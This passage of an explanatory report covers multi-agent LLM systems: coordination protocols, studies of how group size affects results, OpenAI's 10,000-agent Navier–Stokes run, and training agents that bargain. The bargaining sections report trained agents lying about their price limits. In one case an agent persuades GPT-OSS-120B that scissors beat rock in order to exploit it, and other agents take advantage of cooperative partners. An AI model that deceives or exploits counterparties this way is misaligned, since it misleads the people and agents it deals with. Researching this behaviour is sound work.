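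In each round, an agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities. The software, or a language model, combines the sensitivities into a few coordination variables, such as a target for inventory, which guide the agent's next decision:

θᵢ(next round) = θᵢ(this round) + combined sensitivities of agent *i*'s neighbours

Here θᵢ stands for the variables agent *i* uses. If the group needs one answer, such as a meeting date, the protocol takes the median of everyone's values so that a single extreme value has little effect.

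Chopra and colleagues compared this with agents that shared their decisions and reasons but not their sensitivities. They ran three to five trials per setting, using Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for all the agents.

- **Supply chain:** Four firms ordered goods from one another, and customer demand doubled in the fourth round. Sensitivities cut the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251. The group settled down within three or four rounds of the shock, compared with more than ten without them.
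- **Shared fishery:** Twelve fishing companies competed over eight seasons. With sensitivities, fish stocks stayed above a critical level for two seasons longer, but they still collapsed eventually.
- **Film outing:** Twenty agents had to agree on a time and a price. With sensitivities, 70–75% agreed, while the comparison group never got above 35%.

The claim that the protocol works with 200 agents also rests on the film task. According to the text, groups of all sizes reached agreement in three to nine rounds, but the graph's caption gives three to fifteen. The text also describes the graph as a projection, so some of these figures may be estimates. Chopra and colleagues write that both groups used the same consensus rule, but they also describe the comparison group as having no mechanism for aligning the whole network. If that description is right, the median rule could explain much of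 the difference between the groups.

The protocol also assumes that agents are honest, as Chopra and colleagues acknowledge. A fishing company could promise to hold back if others do and then send out its whole fleet, and no rule would penalize it for lying. Sensitivities help agents that want to coordinate, but they don't solve the problem of agents having different owners.

### The objection that fixed messages are too narrow

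Those who favour learning object that whoever defines the message types also decides what the agents can settle. In Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining format, an offer is a list of issues with a share for each. Suppose the shop's seller wants to repair the login code first and have the buyer hold back $10,000 until the work is done. The format has no field for this, so a person would have to add one. Two agents talking freely could agree on it in a few messages. The supply-chain test gives the objection some support. The total cost was $4,251 when sensitivities were written in words and $4,680 when they were expressed as numbers.

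A protocol can avoid much of this problem by letting agents talk freely and fixing only the messages that commit them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market of this kind, built at Microsoft. Its agents can only search, send text, propose orders, pay and fetch new messages. They can discuss anything in the text, but a purchase requires a structured order and a payment. The drawback is that software can't reliably check the text. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their program would miss manipulation in a correctly formatted message.

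Agents can also learn within fixed rules. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), agents bid for tasks with short plans, a formula weighs each plan's cost against its value, and the agents improve their bids using a shared memory of earlier auctions. This moved a substantial part of the work from the largest model to smaller ones. Developers could also train models to bargain within such rules, so they don't always have to choose between training and a written protocol.

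### Tests at the intended scale

Most of these protocols are meant for large, open networks, but few of the tests come close to that. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* comes closest among systems whose agents have different owners. According to its project page, the software can run hundreds of agents at once, and the restaurant experiments had 100 customer agents plus the businesses' agents.

| Protocol or study | Intended use | Largest test | What the agents ran on |
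|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Net | Networks of sensors and processors | A simulation, with no group size given | Conventional programs |
| LLM-X | Large populations of personal assistants | 12 agents answering one other | Python scripts |
| Ripple Effect Protocol | Open networks of agents with different owners | Up to 200 in the film task, 12 in the fishery | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Negotiation between companies over A2A | 2 agents bargaining, 3 in the auction | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout |
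| Magentic Marketplace | Markets with agents on both sides | 100 customer agents, plus businesses | Leading models of 2025 |

The Magentic results are a reason to be cautious about the other protocols. Bansal and colleagues found that the best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search function gave them ideal results, but performance dropped sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a good offer.

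A rule like LLM-X's High policy, which makes the customer's agent wait for every offer, would remove the advantage of replying quickly. But in a market with 500 businesses, the agent would have to read 500 offers for each purchase, and it might still prefer whichever came first in the list.

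## Whether adding agents keeps improving the result

In Microsoft's simulated market, agents did worse as the market grew. But in September 2026, OpenAI assigned about 10,000 agents to a famous problem in mathematics and announced a proof within days. Developers disagree about what a group gains from its size. Some think a large group can reach results that a single agent never would, because its members build on one another's discoveries. Others think it reaches the same results as a single agent, but sooner and at a higher cost.

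A researcher can test whether adding agents improves the result by giving one agent as much time or computation as the whole group used. If the single agent does as well, the group only saved time. Few experiments include this comparison, and almost none do so with hundreds of agents.

### Silo-Bench: when each agent holds part of the data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, tested groups of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents on 30 computing tasks. Each agent received an equal share of the data and no role, and every agent had to submit the answer for the whole data set. The tasks had three levels of difficulty:

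- In collecting tasks, such as finding the largest number in the data, each agent can work out its own result and send it to one agent that compares them all.
- In chain tasks, such as calculating running totals, each agent mainly needs a result from its neighbour.
- In reshuffling tasks, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need data from any other.

Liu and colleagues used three open models from 2025 and three ways of communicating: messages to a named agent, messages to everyone, and shared files. They also gave all the data to a single agent for comparison. The table shows success rates in percent for one of the models, GPT-OSS-120B.

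| Agents | Collecting: one agent / group | Chain: one agent / group | Reshuffling: one agent / group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 / 82.0 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 80.0 / 41.0 |
| 5 | 93.3 / 65.0 | 70.0 / 47.0 | 73.3 / 22.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 / 51.3 | 73.3 / 22.0 | 60.0 / 9.0 |
| 20 | 63.3 / 48.0 | 36.7 / 14.0 | 43.3 / 7.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 / 18.0 | 30.0 / 6.0 | 26.7 / 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 / 10.0 | 13.3 / 5.0 | 10.0 / 0.0 |

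The group did worse than the single agent at every size. But much of its decline as agents were added came from the growing amount of data rather than from coordination. Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so 100 agents faced 50 times as much data as two, and the single agent's success also fell steeply as the data grew. The gap between the group's success and the single agent's is a better measure of the effect of dividing the work. Relative to the single agent, dividing the work lowered success in collecting tasks by 15% with two agents and 50% with 100. In reshuffling tasks, it lowered success by 49% with two agents and 100% with 50 or more.

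DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the three models, but its success rate fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. It did best when agents sent messages to everyone, whereas GPT-OSS-120B did best when agents sent messages to named agents. Liu and colleagues note that communication became sparser as groups grew. Their figures imply that DeepSeek's agents each sent about 14 messages in groups of both 20 and 100, so in the larger groups they heard from a much smaller share of the others.

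The agents often found a sensible way to organise themselves. When they looked for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent without being told to. In reshuffling tasks, however, having such a leader made results worse because it had to process more data than it could handle.

Liu and colleagues' classification of failures only partly supports their conclusion that agents share information well but fail to combine it. In 28.6% of the runs they classified, agents received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer, in one case 619 instead of 620. But the most common failure, in 37.2% of the runs, was answering too early. In one group of 100, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 others, without recognising that it lacked information. In another 29.9%, agents ended with different answers, and some runs had more than one kind of failure.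 The percentages come from about 300 of the 1,620 runs, and half of those 300 succeeded, a higher rate than any of the three models achieved overall.

Silo-Bench also doesn't test groups where they would be most useful, on tasks with too much data for one agent. The single agent received all the data at once, so the data presumably fit in its context window. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure running time, so the results can't show whether the groups were faster. They do show that dividing up a task that one agent can handle may reduce accuracy, at least with models of that generation.

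### Groups and single agents with the same budget

Two other studies find no benefit from small groups once the single agent gets a fair budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested agents on 134 household tasks in a text simulation. A single agent and a team that used two to three times as much computation both solved 73.9% of the tasks. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), agents served customers of airlines, shops and telephone companies, and groups had a success rate 30.5 percentage points lower than single agents on average. About three-quarters of that gap came from attempts in which the agents used up their allowance before finishing.

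*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) reports the opposite for mathematics and physics problems. Agents that had learned strategies for working together averaged 66.7%, while the best member of the team scored 48.8% alone. That member reached 58.7% when it did every step of the team's method itself, with about the same total budget. Always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have scored 59.0%, so the team must have solved some problems that no member had solved alone.

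### Three to five agents that share discoveries

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that communication can produce new results. In this study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, agents played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trial and error. Each game has six to ten levels, and a player that finishes a level knows it has made progress.

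The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no assigned roles and no orchestrator. They shared a message log and a record of scores. Each agent was prompted to declare an approach that no other agent had claimed, publish its findings with evidence, and adopt another agent's approach only if it had clearly produced a better result. Park and colleagues compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working separately.

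| | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Games finished, working separately | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games finished, communicating | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Separate agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The averages are low, but the effect on a few games is large. No single agent finished the game LP85 in 64 attempts, but teams of five finished it in 13 of 20. This difference is too large to be due to chance. Even if a single agent's true success rate were 5%, about the highest rate consistent with 64 failures, at least one of five separate agents would finish the game in only about 23% of attempts.

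Park and colleagues also gave one agent five times the usual number of actions, as many as the whole team had. It still didn't finish LP85, which suggests that groups do more than save time. But when five agents had to split one agent's usual number of actions, they did worse than a single agent, because none of them had enough actions to discover anything worth sharing.

In a second task, agents wrote a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle, and a separate program scored the result. The best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 after three hours. The best of 60 agents working alone, which used the same total agent-hours, scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894.

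The winning team's log shows how the agents built on each other's work. The first agent proposed placing each new piece where it touches as many existing pieces as possible, but its program was too slow to benefit from this. The second read the proposal in the log, wrote its own faster version and extended the search to every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. The third changed the rule to also count contact with the walls of the box, and further refinements brought the team to its final score.

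These figures come from the best runs, not averages, so luck plays a part. When the same model worked in teams of four for up to three days, the better of two teams reached 0.910, below the best three-hour team's score. Park and colleagues attribute this to the small number of attempts. Single agents given three days got no higher than 0.891.

The third task was to compress a program that recognises handwritten digits while keeping it at least 99.4% accurate. Over 96 hours, a team of four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a version of 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the smallest version written by a person was 2,461 bytes. The separate agents were ahead for the first hour, and the team took about 20 hours to pass the human record.

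On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, two communicating agents did no better than two working separately. Park and colleagues suggest that agents there couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better. On the study's other tasks, agents could use a score or a finished level to decide which discovery to copy. The agents in Silo-Bench also lacked such a signal, which may be one reason communication helped them so little.

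The study has two limits that matter for larger groups. Its teams had at most five agents, and Park and colleagues warn that returns may diminish beyond that. Every game that was finished was also one of the same four, out of 25. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark, overcoming obstacles that most teams of the older model could not. This agrees with a result from Kim and colleagues, cited in *Avalon-M1* (2026), that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger.

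### From one agent to 100 with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic tested larger teams for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to *Avalon-M1*, teams of one to 100 agents worked on 24-hour tasks, and scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. Understanding AI reports that most of the gain came between one agent and 10. After two hours, the team of 100 was far ahead of the teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

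For teams of 10 to 100, this result supports the view that more agents mainly save time. It doesn't show whether one agent would eventually catch up with ten, which is closer to what Park and colleagues tested. The two results are compatible, since a few agents may be enough to find different approaches and combine them, with more agents mostly speeding up the search.

Anthropic also compared agents that coordinated a search for security flaws with agents that worked separately. According to Park and colleagues' summary, the coordinating agents found more flaws, but they also searched more of the code and used more tokens. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

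Dochkina's groups didn't improve at all between 8 and 256 agents, but her tasks were so easy that they left little to gain.

### λ: how much faster a larger group works

Economists have a simple way to describe diminishing returns of this kind. If *N* agents work on a task, their effective speed compared with one agent is

speed = *N*^λ

The exponent λ measures how well the work can run in parallel. At λ = 1, 100 agents work 100 times as fast as one, and at λ = 0 they are no faster than one. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people who work on the same thing get in each other's way.

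Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He notes that this is similar to economists' estimates for teams of people. At λ = 0.5, 100 agents are 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast as one, and at λ = 0.7 they are 100^0.7 ≈ 25 times as fast. Since they use 100 times as much computation per hour, the same task takes 4 to 10 times as much computation in total.

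| Agents | Speed compared with one agent | Total computation for the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 to 5 times | 2 to 3.2 times |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 1,000 | 32 to 126 times | 8 to 32 times |
| 10,000 | 100 to 631 times | 16 to 100 times |

Doubling a group of any size makes it 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. At 10,000 agents, a group at the top of that range is six times as fast as one at the bottom.

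Estimates for other systems could fall outside Ord's range. Moonshot AI claims a 4.5-fold speedup for Kimi K2.5, which would mean a λ of only about 0.33 if all 100 sub-agents were working, though the orchestrator may have used far fewer. *Avalon-M1* fits the same kind of formula to organisations of agents and finds that their code output grows more slowly than the number of agents, while their public messages grow faster. A larger group would then spend a larger share of its effort on communication.

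The formula has no upper limit, but most work includes steps that have to follow one another. If those steps make up 5% of the work, even an unlimited number of agents can't finish more than 20 times as fast as one. An exponent that Ord estimated from smaller groups could therefore be too optimistic for 10,000 agents.

The formula also assumes that one agent would eventually finish the task. On LP85, no single agent succeeded even with five times the usual number of actions, so there is no single-agent finishing time to compare with the team's. Because λ measures how much time a group saves, it can't be used to describe what Park and colleagues found there.

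### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest group of agents any company has described worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which model how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had proved that a singularity can form.

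OpenAI describes the run as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that AI had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents ran on an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra.
2. The researchers divided the agents into groups of different sizes. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
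3. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
4. A group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours. It showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can develop a singularity even when no outside force acts on the fluid.
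5. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available.
6. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put these into new prompts for the others. The group that found the proof had received such a prompt.
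7. That group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

The agents organised the work inside each group, but people decided which problem each group worked on and which results passed between groups, so the run was only partly self-organised.

The 10,000 agents also probably didn't work on the problem for the full 88 hours. OpenAI concentrated its agents on Navier–Stokes only after the Euler group finished, which left about 38 hours if that group started at the same time as the others.

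The agents on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for about every 48,000 tokens. They spent almost all of their output on their own reasoning and tools. If 10,000 agents took part, each sent an average of about 270 messages and wrote about 13 million tokens. The averages are lower if there were more agents. Across all the problems, agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens.

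10,000 agents can form about 50 million pairs, so 2.7 million messages could have directly connected only a small fraction of those pairs, unless many messages went to several agents at once. OpenAI hasn't said how the agents chose whom to write to.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs for the unreleased model may be quite different.

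### How far mathematicians accept the proof

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the proof passed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove. On the day of the announcement, Quanta called the result a potential turning point if it holds up to further scrutiny. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, said he was thrilled it was solved. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

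The dispute is mainly about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for most of a year, partly with OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that its model had solved the Euler problem independently and by a different method, although the Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

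Both teams also relied on a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years, so the size of the group explains only part of the agents' success. In *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post at Columbia University, Peter Woit asks OpenAI to publish the prompts, the training data and the dates. Those records would help settle who deserves credit and show other researchers how much the agents contributed at each stage.

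### How much 10,000 agents contributed

Understanding AI reports that Brown, the OpenAI researcher, said in Patel's podcast interview *Noam Brown* (2026) that he wouldn't attribute even 10% of the Navier–Stokes result to the use of many agents. He gives most of the credit to the model. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried a smaller run because running thousands of agents is so expensive. *Avalon-M1* adds that OpenAI hadn't tried a single agent either.

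Brown works on multi-agent research, so he has no obvious motive to play it down, although OpenAI benefits when people credit its models. The Euler result partly supports his view, since the same model solved a hard problem with only about 100 agents. But the Euler problem was easier than Navier–Stokes, so the result doesn't show that 100 agents could have solved both.

The 10% is also hard to interpret. If neither an older model with 10,000 agents nor the new model alone would have found the proof, then both the new model and the group were necessary, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

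Ord's estimate suggests roughly how long a smaller run would have taken. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 and the group worked for the full 88 hours, 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days, and one agent between one and six years. This calculation applies an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol to a stronger model, and it assumes that one agent would have succeeded eventually. If so, using 10,000 agents saved a great deal of time but was not necessary. OpenAI could test this by running 1,000 agents on the same version of the model, without the ideas that the larger group produced.

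Brown doesn't expect speed to grow in proportion to the number of agents. According to a Chinese account of the interview, Xu's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, he attributed this to communication overhead, duplicated work and each agent having only part of the group's information.

### One large group or several smaller ones

A developer with a budget for 100 agents can have them all work separately and keep the best result, put them all in one team, or split them into several teams that work separately and keep the best team's result. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares these options and finds that several teams did better than both alternatives. Their lead over separate agents grew with the budget.

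Dividing 100 agents into several teams can work better than using one large team or having each agent work alone, because teamwork raises the average result and the developer can still choose the best of several results. Suppose that single agents' scores are normally distributed, with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 will then score about 75. A single team of 100 might average 70, but the developer gets only one attempt. If teams of ten average 65 with a standard deviation of 8, the best of ten teams will score about 77.

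OpenAI's run had some of this structure, because separate groups tried different approaches before Codex passed on their best ideas. But OpenAI shared results between groups while they were still working, which could help a stuck group but could also lead all the groups towards the same mistake.

The comparison is weakest for large teams. Teams of more than ten agents ran on only four tasks, with one to five runs for each size. The agents communicated through a simple forum, and in teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index showed each agent only the newest posts and those it hadn't read. A better forum might have helped the large teams more than the small ones.

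Using several teams also requires a reliable way to pick the best result. A program can score a packing of shapes, and Lean can check a proof. For a market report or a national policy, the developer would have to choose among the teams' answers in some other way.

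## What training does to agents whose interests differ

Unlike the members of a research team, agents that buy and sell for different owners don't share a score. Developers can train them to negotiate by rewarding each agent for the deals it gets. That could make them better at finding trades that suit both sides, or better at taking as much as the other side lets them.

### Why selfish training ends in defection

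In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if they all act that way. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and took some of the sites offline.

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version that Piche and colleagues used, they earn these points:

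| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Agent 3, partner 3 | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | Agent 1, partner 1 |

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns the agent 3*p* points on average, and defecting earns it 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p* points, whatever *p* is, so reinforcement learning makes the agent defect more and more often. The partner also learns to defect, and both end up with 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

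If the game lasts several rounds, cooperating can earn an agent more points than defecting. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did last. Over ten rounds, its partner earns 30 points by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. But early in training neither agent retaliates reliably, so defecting still scores well, and both may settle on it before either learns to punish it. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found in 1996 that small neural networks tended to settle on defecting.

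### What selfish agents did with a message channel

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained pairs of small neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. The agents took turns, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. Some pairs saw each other's proposals, which were binding, and some could exchange strings of symbols that had no initial meaning and were not binding. Self-interested agents were rewarded with the value of their own items, while prosocial agents were rewarded with the total for both. The table shows the joint value each kind of pair achieved, as a share of the maximum.

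| Agents | No communication | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

The self-interested agents bargained through proposals and didn't use the symbols to communicate, mostly sending the same one repeatedly. In prosocial pairs, one agent learned to report its values and the other worked out the best division. A classifier given the prosocial pairs' messages recovered the reporting agent's values 81% of the time. With self-interested pairs, its accuracy was 25%, compared with 20% for a baseline given no messages.

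Game theory predicts this result. A self-interested agent could gain by misreporting its values, so its partner has no reason to act on the report, and the agent then has no reason to make it informative. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes a similar failure in experiments from 2019. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would help, because an agent that was lied to could retaliate in the next game.

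One self-interested agent also trained with a community of ten, only one of which was prosocial. When the agent moved first and used proposals, being able to tell the members apart helped it take advantage of the prosocial one, raising its score against that member from 81% to 96% of the maximum.

Language models start out differently because they already share a language. Even before any training, a selfish one can send a persuasive message, true or false.

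### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Piche and colleagues tested whether language models' habits of politeness and fairness would protect them from this drift. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The game above, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall it from their training data.
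- **Split:** The agents divide hats, books and balls. Each type is worth 1 or 10 points per item to each agent, and both know all the values. Both say how many items they want, and if they ask for more than there are, they receive shares in proportion to their demands.
- **Trust-and-Split:** The agents divide ten coins. Each sees its own hand from rock-paper-scissors but not the other's. Coins are worth 10 points each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange one message each and then make their demands.

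In Trust-and-Split, the best joint strategy is to report hands honestly and give all the coins to the agent that values them more. The pair then earns 100 points a round, or 50 each on average. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins, and the pair earns 50 + 5 = 55 points, or 27.5 each.

Every model ended up greedy in every game under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model played against itself and each side learned from its own score. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the greedy score and drifted down to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their hands truthfully and then both demanded all the coins.

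Rewarding both agents for their joint score worked far better when they played each other. They earned 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But against greedy agents they earned 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Any agent trained only with partners that share its goal, as the Kimi Team's orchestrator was, is at risk of being exploited this way, because that training doesn't teach it to defend itself.

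### An update that takes the partner into account

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted a method that had worked on small networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an agent's advantage in each round, which is how much higher its score was from that round on than its average in comparable games.

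Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. The new method gives the action in round *t* this credit instead:

credit(*t*) = A₁(*t*) + β · γ · A₂(*t*) · Σ γ^(*t* − *k*) · A₁(*k*), summed over all earlier rounds *k*

A₁ is the agent's advantage and A₂ is its partner's. The discount γ is slightly below 1 and gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. Training then changes the agent's weights θ in proportion to the average over many games of

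Σₜ credit(*t*) · ∇ log π(*a*ₜ)

where ∇ log π(*a*ₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action *a*ₜ more likely. With β = 0, the formula is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The added term multiplies the partner's advantage by how well the agent has done recently. Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. In the second round, the agent makes a generous move that costs it 1 point and gains its partner 2, so A₁ is −1 and A₂ is 2. Ordinary training would discourage the move. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +2, the credit is −1 + 0.5 · 0.9 · 2 · (0.9 · 2) = +0.62, and training encourages the move. If the first-round advantage was −2, the credit is −2.62, and training discourages the move more strongly than ordinary training would. Over many games, the agent learns to be generous after good rounds and to hold back after bad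 ones, much like tit-for-tat.

Two other changes supported the new update. In about half of the games, the agent played against a saved earlier version of itself, so that it didn't adapt only to its own latest habits. The researchers also compared games that began from the same random draw, so that luck in the draw didn't count as skill. When they set β to zero, the agents turned greedy in every run. Without the earlier versions, agents in Split scored about 83 points, the greedy level, instead of 111. Without the matched draws, agents in Trust-and-Split scored 27 points instead of 41.

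The training requires the partner's advantages. A developer has these when both agents are its own, but a competitor would be unlikely to share them. Once trained, the agent doesn't need them and sees only what any player sees.

### How the opponent-aware agents treated others

Piche and colleagues trained eight copies of Qwen-2.5-7B this way for each game and paired them with different partners. The table shows average points per round, with the agent's score first.

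| Agent | Partner | Split | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent-aware | Itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Opponent-aware | Cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Opponent-aware | Greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The opponent-aware agents did much better with each other than greedy agents did with each other, and they lost little to greedy partners. But they took more than their share from partners that always cooperated, so the method taught them to cooperate more reliably with agents that might retaliate than with agents that never would.

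The runs behind these averages varied widely. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy score. If those two earned 27.5 points each, the other six averaged about 46 out of 50, so the method worked very well in most runs. When Piche and colleagues repeated the training with the same settings on another open model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output. The method may need separate tuning for each model.

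They also trained new agents to exploit a fixed partner. In Trust-and-Split, one learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model running with low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. When the new agent had scissors and its partner had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano was also exploitable, though it was tested in only one run. New agents trained against a fixed opponent-aware agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned more.

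This is good evidence that an opponent-aware agent can withstand a learning opponent, at least in a simple game with ten rounds. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar partners, because the trained partners in the table came from the same Qwen model and the others were simple fixed strategies.

### Training for profit

The main 2026 bargaining studies trained agents on profit alone. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one buyer against one fixed seller. Both used the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they haggled over 802 real products. The buyer's reward was the share it kept of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. It lost a full point if it offered more than its budget.

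At first, the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, but then the seller often refused to deal. The buyer raised its opening offers until sales recovered, then later lowered them again, this time keeping the seller talking. In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and offered its whole budget on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10 and went up to $30, and the seller accepted after the buyer falsely said it couldn't go higher.

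On 128 new products, the trained buyer kept 84% of the gap when it made a deal, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4, and both closed about 92% of negotiations. The skill partly carried over to an unfamiliar seller running on GPT-5.4. Against that seller, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer, but it closed only 75% of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 closed 91%. Liu and colleagues also give 0.41 as the trained buyer's share per completed deal. It can't be both if a quarter of the negotiations earned nothing, but on either reading the trained buyer earned more on average than GPT-5.4.

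*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which one seller trains against three fixed buyers. The seller had seven messages to divide among the buyers and couldn't see their budgets. After training, it sold to the richest buyer in 99.5% of its deals and captured 70% of the gap between its cost and the list price. GPT-5.1 sold to the richest buyer in 38% of its deals and captured 18% of the gap.

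The researchers then tested the seller with five buyers, nine messages and a different spread of budgets. These buyers were only partly new to the seller, because they came from three stages of one training run and the seller had trained against one of those stages.

| Seller, with five buyers | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Share of the gap captured per deal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
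| Trained seller | 70.7% | 77% | 0.54 |
| Same model before training | 73.7% | 19% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.1% | 42% | 0.40 |

The trained seller still earned the most, but about a quarter of the negotiations ended without a deal, even though GPT-5.1's results suggest one was possible. The seller's training may explain this. In training, one of the three buyers could always afford the list price, so insisting on that price until somebody accepted usually worked. In the new test, each buyer had a 20% chance of being able to afford it, so in about a third of the markets none of the five could. In a sample conversation, the seller told buyers that it couldn't go below $34.99 for an item that cost it $18.75, and then sold the item for $32.50.

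Unlike those two studies, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty. Buyer and seller agents haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and there was always a price that would suit both. GPT-5.2 graded the agents' honesty about their own price limits from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Untrained models already scored below 2. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side.

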